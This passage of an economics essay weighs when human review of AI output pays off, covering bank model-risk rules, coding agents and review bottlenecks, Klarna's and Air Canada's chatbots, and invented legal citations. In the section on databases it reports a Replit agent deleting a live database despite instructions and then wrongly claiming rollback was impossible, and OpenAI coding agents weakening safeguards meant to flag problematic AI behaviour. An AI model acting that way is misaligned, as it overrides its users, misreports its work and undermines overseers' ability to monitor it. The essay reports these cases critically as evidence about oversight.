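The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. The changes would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had agreed their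 negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until a new law takes effect, lenders remain subject to the article as the court interpreted it. The EU's AI Act separately classes the scoring of individuals for credit as high-risk.

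### Checking the model instead of the loan

American bank regulators focus their advice on the model that makes the decisions. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate a model, normally before its first use, and then compare its predictions with what happens. It also calls for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force changes. These experts can supervise thousands of loans at once without having to look at any individual application.

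The new guidance is looser than its predecessor. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that lets an AI agent assess applications must therefore design most of its own controls, without the detailed federal advice on validation that exists for conventional scoring formulas.

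Comparing predictions with outcomes also works better for approvals than for refusals. A bank can check whether 5% of the borrowers it rated at a 5% risk of default did default. It can't do this for the applicants it refused, who are the people Article 22 and the duty to give reasons protect.

### How much the cost of an error explains

The size of the largest possible loss does not explain why people stayed longer in lending than in trading. Knight's $460 million loss equals the losses from about 77,000 defaults on the $10,000 loans in the earlier example. Yet no regulator requires a person to approve each order, while European law entitles an individual to human intervention over one small loan.

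The harm an error can do explains which loans a bank reviews. It also explains why trading relies on limits, once we account for how much a limit can reduce the loss. A broker can stop a faulty program at $100 million or at $2 million, because all its errors add up to a single position measured in money. A lender can cap its total losses in much the same way, but the cap doesn't reduce the harm to an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses.

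The refused borrower's rights come from a judgement about fairness, which the break-even rule leaves out. They also make the lender account for some of the borrower's loss, which the rule omits when the lender counts only its own money. The value of a right to human intervention still depends on the share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who sees only the score will usually repeat the refusal, but one who can see the underlying records and has the authority to overrule the software may find that it counted a repaid debt as unpaid.

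## Software development

A programmer who breaks a website usually learns of it within minutes and can restore the previous version, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses an applicant may never find out. Programming has moved faster than most office work towards letting AI act alone. The first widely used AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, appeared in June 2022 and only suggested code as the programmer typed. Coding agents, which work through a whole task without waiting for a person, came into wide use in 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that AI now writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

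### Testing, undoing and releasing in steps

Programmers write automated tests along with their programs. A test for an online shop might put items costing $20 and $30 in a basket and confirm that the total is $50. A computer can run thousands of such tests in minutes, so checking code can cost far less than checking a diagnosis.

Programmers can also undo a change that causes trouble, which restores the earlier code. Version-control software records each change as a "commit", which *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes as a reversible change to the code.

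Companies that run software on their own servers can release a change to, say, 1% of users first and have monitoring software withdraw it if errors rise. A fault then affects few people, and only briefly, which lowers L, the loss from an error. The trial also produces evidence quickly. If the new version handles 10,000 requests in its first minute without a failure, the 3/p rule puts its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. By comparison, the clinic in the break-even example needed 140 days to collect 14,000 cases.

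These safeguards catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, gave an early-2025 model real tasks from software projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR inspected by hand was ready to use. Newer models do far better, but passing tests still doesn't show that code is secure or that other programmers can maintain it.

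### How a coding agent works

The Brazilian delivery company iFood has more than 15,000 repositories, which are stores of code for separate projects. OpenAI's customer story *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories* describes how coding agents work on them. Software copies a repository into a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and opens a separate branch so that the agent's edits don't change the main version. A coding agent typically reads the code, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Software then submits the result as a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version. At iFood the average run costs four US cents.

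A person can approve each command an AI agent runs, each finished change or each release. Approving each command gives the closest control, but an agent may run hundreds in one task, and a programmer who has approved fifty harmless ones may not read the next one carefully. A sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do, as fenced roads do in a mine, so the agent can run many commands without approval.

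Most teams instead have a person review pull requests. When part of ChatGPT slows down, an automatic alert starts an agent that investigates and proposes a fix, an engineer reviews the fix, and another agent checks the result after release. OpenAI reports more than 1,700 such investigations in just over three months. Another OpenAI team built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The team relied on layers of tests and on sandboxes, and people reviewed pull requests in batches. The engineer who described the project still listed unsafe actions by agents among its problems.

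### When checking becomes the bottleneck

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month.

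He and colleagues estimated how much of this AI caused by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They removed company-wide trends by using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The size of the effect is uncertain because two alternative methods gave smaller average effects that chance could explain, and because developers chose when to start using AI.

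The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the record doesn't show which.

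The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise as human review declined. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many faults that AI reviewers missed. This is some evidence against the assumption by Catalini and colleagues that AI cannot take over the checking, but it is limited because people revert only the errors they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI budgets, and He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper limit for the industry.

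AI reviewers have looked weaker elsewhere. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed, though people may have chosen to review the more promising ones. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of respondents used AI to draft review comments under human supervision, and 13% to 23% let it comment by itself.

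Writing code has become cheaper than reviewing it. By April 2026, the company studied by He and colleagues was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. Half an hour of a reviewer's time, at an assumed $80 an hour, would cost $40.

Demirer and colleagues looked for the same bottleneck across the industry by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete and both supervised and autonomous agents made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions ready for use. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in each app's first three months did not.

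Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the work of reviewing and releasing it. For a single stage in which the two inputs start out equally important, output is

Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

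where A is the amount of code and H the human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.

A release is an imperfect unit of output because some releases contain more improvements than others. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, and many websites change daily without publishing numbered releases. The figures are good evidence that finished software has grown more slowly than code, but they can't show how much of the delay is due to review.

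### Changes that no person reviewed

Estimates of how much code is merged without human review vary widely. Bodkin and colleagues studied open projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests by agents on public GitHub projects over time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects.

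| Code examined | Share without human review |
|---|---|
| One company, all pull requests (He and colleagues) | 11% before the target, 32% by 2026 |
| Open AI projects, changes with detectable AI use (Bodkin and colleagues) | about 28% |
| Open AI projects, accounts that submit in bulk (Bodkin and colleagues) | over 70% |
| Public projects, merged agent changes (Agarwal and colleagues) | over 50% in mid-2025, about 14% in early 2026 |
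| Popular projects, all agent proposals (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*) | 84% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The 84% includes proposals that nobody merged, and a maintainer may have read a change without leaving a record. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer. In the data from Bodkin and colleagues, changes with and without detectable AI use differ by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappears when every contributor counts equally.

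Lack of review also matters more for an agent's code, because the reviewer may be the first person to read it. When a person writes the code, the reviewer is a second reader, like the second radiologist in breast screening. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level by June 2026, so even reviewed code may get less attention than before.

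Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test whether people still understand what their agents produce. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work and question the staff responsible, who would have to answer without AI. A failed audit would stop any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme, and a developer could understand faulty code and still approve it.

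### Uneven results inside one company

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

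Success rates differed more between tasks than they improved over time. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, but only 35% of the time at launching them. They succeeded 25% of the time on code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

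These rates affect how much supervision is worth paying for. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of failures and each uncaught failure causes a loss. By the break-even rule, checking an agent that monitors training runs is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about seven times as much as a check. For serving code, the threshold is about twice the cost of a check. The real thresholds are higher, because some failures are obvious without a review. All these tasks come from one company whose staff use the same tools, so a single pace for "software" would hide most of the variation.

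### Databases, payments and aircraft

Reverting a change restores the code but may not undo the code's effects, such as deleting data. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people create programs by describing them. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development.

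Lemkin's instruction could not stop the agent because the agent still had permission to delete the data. A safer arrangement gives the agent a copy to work on and requires a person to approve any command that alters the original. Companies have reason to do the same where an agent could send money or expose a password, since they may be unable to undo either. The payment card industry's security standard requires documented approval from an authorised party for changes to live systems that handle card data, and the card companies enforce the standard through contracts.

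Supervisors also need to protect the checks. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI's October 2026 incident report, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent can edit the tests or the monitoring, a clean result proves little. Reverting a change can also do harm, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed their new code.

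Developers of aircraft software can't rely on quick reversal, because a fault may cause a crash before anyone can correct it. American and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could bring down the aircraft, and none if it would not affect safety. At the top level, they must trace each requirement to the code and the tests that cover it. If a system acts only when the wheels are down and the speed is low, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Someone other than the developer must verify much of the work.

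The standard doesn't forbid AI from writing code, and a tool can replace a human verifier if its users first qualify it by showing that it does the job reliably. But a tool that writes code at the highest safety level, with nobody checking the output, must meet requirements about as strict as those for the aircraft's own software. Meeting them is very hard for a language model because it may give different answers to the same request.

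Aviation regulators examine how developers work because testing alone can't show that software is safe enough. They expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test machine.

Medical software follows a similar pattern. The international standard IEC 62304, which the FDA recognises, requires the most documentation where a fault could kill or seriously injure someone. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so it can't simply try such a change on 1% of patients.

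### Does reversibility explain the pace?

Other features of the software industry could also explain why it let AI work unsupervised sooner. Programmers build coding tools for themselves, so they know what the tools should do and can quickly tell when one fails. Most software companies also need no licence. The company that He and colleagues studied could decide to reduce human review itself, whereas Doctronic needed Utah to suspend a rule before its software could renew prescriptions. Software suppliers' contracts also commonly limit what they owe customers for faults, so they have less reason to keep human review.

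These advantages help explain why coding agents spread early, but they apply about equally to work on a web page and on a live database. Programmers need no personal licence for either and can use the same agents for both. The two differ in whether programmers can undo a mistake and how much damage it does. Aircraft software is less useful for separating the explanations, because it is strictly regulated and its errors are both hard to reverse and very harmful.

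Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency, provide a better test of the reversibility explanation. Their developers usually need no licence and build many of their own tools, but normally nobody can edit a contract after its launch or take back stolen money. In 2016 an attacker drained more than $50 million from a fund called The DAO, and investors recovered the money only because most of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite its records. Established projects now commonly pay outside specialists to audit their contracts before launch, even where no law requires it. This fits the explanation, although the large sums at stake would encourage audits anyway.

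Reversibility can't fully explain how soon a single company lets AI work unsupervised. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain small enough to be chance. Programmers can revert changes equally easily in both, but the newer repositories use more modern technology, which agents may handle better. Demirer and colleagues attribute AI's early arrival in programming to the structure of code and the large amount available for training. Those advantages lower the error rate p, while reversibility lowers the loss L. A company could therefore have good reason to let agents work alone in its new code years before its old code.

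## Customer service and court filings

An airline's chatbot can answer a passenger before any staff member has seen the answer. If the airline's lawyer uses a chatbot to draft a court brief, the lawyer must sign the brief and take responsibility for every case it cites. The same language model could do both jobs, so its reliability alone can't explain why the lawyer has to check its work and the customer service staff don't.

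### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. According to the results OpenAI lists, Klarna also reported that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as much as people did, and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%. Klarna said customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and it expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna had begun 2023 with steep losses, so it had good reason to cut costs.

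The claim about 700 agents implies that each agent would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or more than 150 per working day. People could manage that only if most chats were short and they dealt with several at once, so many of the chats were probably simple.

In 2025 Klarna partly changed course. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting costs first had lowered the quality of service. The Ukrainian news site Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки* reports that the company started a trial, with only two agents at that point, in which support agents work remotely and log in when needed, much like Uber drivers. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know that they could always speak to a person.

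Klarna has since recruited more support staff for complex cases, but it has not returned to its earlier staffing level. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* puts Klarna's workforce at about 3,000, down from about 7,000 in 2022, and reports that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He plans to get there by not replacing people who leave. These numbers cover every job at Klarna, so they don't show what share of chats now reaches a person.

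Other companies report smaller shares. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, a chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. Ingka retrained many of the affected staff as interior design advisers. IBTimes UK also cites a CNBC report that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI later made a costly reversal.

Klarna's two-thirds and Ikea's 47% are the companies' own figures for the share of enquiries the software handles, which is easier to count than the share it resolves. A customer who gives up and closes the window may look the same in the records as one who got the right answer. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat enquiries is better evidence, but repeat enquiries would also fall if frustrated customers stopped writing. An independent researcher could measure how many enquiries are resolved by asking a random sample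 of customers, a week later, whether their problem had been solved. Without such a survey, the share of customer service that AI resolves alone remains uncertain, though it is clearly large at some companies.

### Why a way out to a person is cheap

Promising customers that they can always reach a person, as Klarna does, can cost far less than having a person approve each reply. Suppose that an assistant handles 1,000 chats, that approving its replies costs $1 per chat, and that a chat with a human agent costs $5. Approving everything costs $1,000. If the company instead provides a human agent only to the 100 customers who ask for one, it pays $500, and the other 900 don't have to wait for approval. At these invented prices, the promise costs less as long as fewer than one customer in five asks for a person.

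Customers also help the company find the chats that need attention. A customer who asks for a refund on a broken lamp and gets advice on changing the bulb knows something has gone wrong and can report it. A robotaxi, by contrast, can call for help only when its software recognises a problem.

Customers can get an AI assistant's error corrected only if they notice it in time. They are unlikely to notice a wrong answer about a rule they don't know, because it looks just like a right one. A company that wants to save money can also hide the button that leads to a person, which reduces complaints without reducing errors.

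### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

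In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate and Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on it.

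Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the software may well have been simpler than a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning applies equally to language models.

Liability of this size gives a company little reason to have a person check the chatbot's answers. C$812 was worth about US$600 at the time. If Klarna's expected $40 million came from 2.3 million chats a month all year, it gained about $1.45 per chat. It could then have paid out $600 on one chat in 400 and still broken even. Most customers who lose money this way will never bring a claim. If one in 50 does, an error costs the company $12 on average. A reviewer who costs $1 per chat and catches 70% of such errors would then be worth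 paying only if the chatbot made them in at least about 12% of chats. If the company had to cover every customer's loss, review would be worth paying for at an error rate fifty times lower. This gap is the liability wedge that Catalini and colleagues describe.

The ruling still gives companies a reason to correct the software. When Moffatt complained, an airline representative admitted the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. One correction protects every later passenger who asks the same question, which makes it a much better investment than a reviewer.

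### What a lawyer's signature means

Neither side in the Moffatt case had a lawyer. Moffatt appeared alone, and an employee represented Air Canada. Most courts let people speak for themselves but restrict who may speak for others. American states reserve legal advice and representation for licensed lawyers, much as they reserve prescribing for licensed clinicians, though they disagree about what counts as advice rather than general information. In England and Wales, anyone may give ordinary legal advice, but conducting a lawsuit or speaking for someone in the higher courts generally requires authorisation.

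Lawyers also take on a personal duty with each document they file. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, and people without a lawyer to sign their own. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) cites a 2024 appeals court ruling, *Park v. Kim*, that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on.

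Lawyers can't hand off their duty to check what they file. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let others use his login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. One still contained a line of AI output introducing a "revised and more coherent version" of the text. The court treated this as evidence that he had abandoned his duties under Rule 11. It imposed a financial penalty on him and his client and referred him to its grievance committee.

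Other countries reach a similar result through professional discipline. In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, warned them about misuse of AI after receiving 42 reports in a year. Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI* (2026) summarises the SRA's position that AI has no legal personality, so the people who use it remain responsible. Rivers reached the same conclusion about Air Canada's website.

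The signature rule requires a person to be involved when a document is filed with the court, but it allows AI to write the entire document and leaves the signer to decide how carefully to check it.

### Invented cases since 2023

Language models sometimes produce citations to court decisions that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the court found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

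Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of court cases involving material invented by AI. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and a few in which this was only alleged. The count stood at 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British count by the barrister Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier.

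The problem of invented citations seems to be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools. The latest figure will probably rise as he finds more decisions, but cases fell about 19% from the first quarter to the third, while lawyers were probably using AI more. The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

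Specialised research tools, which search a legal database before answering, reduce errors but do not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers. Newer versions are probably better, but in April 2026 a US appeals court still had to deal with a lawyer who had used one of the leading products.

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. Of the 587 entries that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest, about $110,000, was imposed on a lawyer in an Oregon case. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports more typical $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers in Delaware.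 Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes an Ontario costs order that an expert called the highest in Canada.

Some consequences are heavier than fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In the *Flycatcher* case in New York, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more invented ones after the court questioned him. The judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem.

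The median fine of $3,000 gives a lawyer little financial reason to check citations. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases, finding and reading the relevant passage in each takes 10 minutes, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all would cost $3,000, so a lawyer on a fixed fee would gain nothing by checking even if an unchecked brief were certain to bring the fine. If the penalty were instead a suspension that cost $100,000 in lost income, checking would be worthwhile whenever the risk of suspension exceeded 3%. The threat to a lawyer's licence therefore probably gives lawyers a much stronger reason to check than the typical fine does.

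Lawyers can save time by only searching for each case to confirm that it exists, but this misses many errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that provides legal documents, analyzed 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. Somebody has to read the decision to find the misdescriptions and false quotations.

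### Legal work with less supervision

Lawyers have let software work much more freely on documents that never reach a judge. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers label a few thousand as relevant or irrelevant, software learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and the lawyers read a random sample of the emails it rejected. A US federal court approved this method in 2012. If a sample of 1,500 rejected emails contains nothing relevant, the lawyers can be about 95% confident that less than 0.2% of the rejected emails are relevant, though in a pile of a million that could still be nearly 2,000 emails.

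Standard contracts also need little attention from lawyers. Once a company's lawyers approve a confidentiality agreement, software can fill in the names and dates for thousands of business partners. The lawyers supervise the template, as a bank's experts supervise a lending model. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes the legal journalist Joe Patrice, who finds AI useful for sifting evidence and handling contracts but distrusts agents that do a legal job from start to finish. He thinks lawyers who don't see the intermediate steps are more likely to miss mistakes.

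In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services solely through AI. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is still in time and whether the debtor is solvent. It drafts a reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor doesn't pay, it can prepare the claim, respond to the defence and assemble the trial papers.

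The approval took eight months and came with several safeguards. The client must approve every step. The software can't propose case law, which removes the best-known source of error, much as Waymo kept its early cars out of heavy rain. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At first, Garfield also had to supervise claims more closely. One founder, Philip Young, read the documents in live cases and planned to check only a risk-based sample once he was confident in them.

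Garfield's clients therefore check its work, but they can catch only some of its errors. A plumber knows whether a customer paid the bill, but probably not whether the claim form relies on the right rule. Once the solicitors check only samples, nobody with legal training reads most of the documents before the client sends them.

The AI law firm Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. The client, a freelance consultant, recovered £7,000 after paying about £400 in fees, and the judge dismissed a counterclaim. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that no lawyer handled the work before trial. A human barrister presented the case and called the AI's documents "more than sufficient" for that trial. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) adds that the barrister joined shortly before the trial.

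One victory is weak evidence of quality, since a client with a good claim might have won anyway. The firm says it has processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, but an error rate for those claims would be better evidence. Other firms are following with more human involvement. Conclusive Legal, which launched in November 2026 after SRA approval, offers fixed-price litigation and describes itself as "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

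### Why the lawyer has to check

The harm from an error explains part of the difference. Moffatt lost about C$650 and got it back, while the client in *Flycatcher* lost an entire case. Garfield's £10,000 limit fits this explanation, and Young expects people to want human lawyers in larger cases. But Rule 11 applies to federal cases of any size, and an invented citation doesn't always do much damage. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana judge who found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion, fined the lawyer $1,000 and still granted part of the motion.

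A lawyer's personal duty means that somebody must approve a filing, but it doesn't ensure that the person reads it. Hundreds of American lawyers have signed briefs that contained invented cases. In a Delaware case, a third lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute also took responsibility for its errors.

Document review is a better comparison with court filings than customer service is, because the same lawyers do both, in the same lawsuits and under a similar duty. American lawyers must sign both court filings and responses to document requests, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry. Courts accept sampling as reasonable for millions of emails, but they expect lawyers to read every case they cite. A signature requirement can therefore go with either sampling or a full check.

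One reason for the difference is that a lawyer can read 60 decisions in a day or two, but not a million emails. Another is that the opponent can look up the citations, but can't see the relevant emails that software wrongly set aside. Lawyers still need to check their own citations, because leaving errors for the opponent to find costs the opponent money and takes up the judge's time. Rule 11 and awards like the one in *Flycatcher* shift that expense to the lawyer who signed. Air Canada's passengers had no expert to check its chatbot, so its errors were less likely to be noticed.

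Lawyers' self-interest explains some of the rules but not this pattern. Law firms let software take over much of document review, even though it used to bring them many billable hours. Lawyers also don't profit when courts penalise self-represented litigants for citing invented cases. Licensing does serve lawyers' interests by limiting who may compete with them, but it also protects clients, who can complain to a regulator and claim on a firm's insurance.

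A strict ban on unlicensed practice can leave some people using AI with less supervision. It can stop a company from selling a service like Garfield's, but it doesn't stop people who can't afford a lawyer from asking a general chatbot to write their court papers, with no solicitor to read even a sample of what it writes. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted.

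## Laws on oversight, liability and insurance that cover every industry

The law has two ways to affect how long a person supervises an AI. It can require an organisation to have a person present, just as a lawyer has to sign every brief, or it can make somebody pay for the harm. Air Canada, for example, can let its chatbot answer alone as long as it pays for the wrong answers. Until recently, most such rules applied to a single trade, such as flying or medicine. Legislators in Europe and the United States are now writing rules for AI in general, and insurers are deciding how much of the cost they will cover.

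### A duty to be present and a duty to pay

The clinic in the break-even example pays $30 per case for a review that catches 70% of errors, and each error costs $200,000. If its software improved until it erred in one case in 10,000, errors would cost an average of $20 per case without review and $6 with it, so the clinic would be spending $30 to save $14. A human-presence rule would require the review even if the software erred once in a billion cases. If the clinic instead had to pay for all the harm, it would stop reviewing once errors became rarer than about 1 in 4,700. At one error in 10,000 cases, it would then pay injured patients an average of $20 per case.

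Liability has this effect only if the clinic pays for the harm. If it bore only 10% of the loss, it would drop the reviewer at an error rate of 1 in 470, when reviews were still preventing far more in patient losses than they cost. Patients may not know that software caused their injury, may find a lawsuit too expensive, or may win against a company that has no money. A presence rule doesn't depend on anyone suing, which is its main advantage where harm is hard to trace.

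American courts reached a version of the break-even rule in a case about an absent supervisor. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. He concluded that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours.

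Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the improved clinic could therefore drop its reviewer and owe nothing, leaving patients to bear the $20. Under strict liability, it would pay the $20 whether or not it was careless, so it would still gain from improving the software. Courts seldom make this calculation. They often ask what other professionals do, so the first clinic to drop its reviewers takes a legal risk that the tenth does not.

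### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on supervision. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse any result, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of the automation bias seen in radiologists.

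The EU AI Act rarely requires a person to approve each decision an AI system makes. Oversight has to match the risk and the system's level of autonomy, so having a person monitor the system and step in when needed may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing and border control where two checks would be disproportionate, although a false match there can lead to an arrest.

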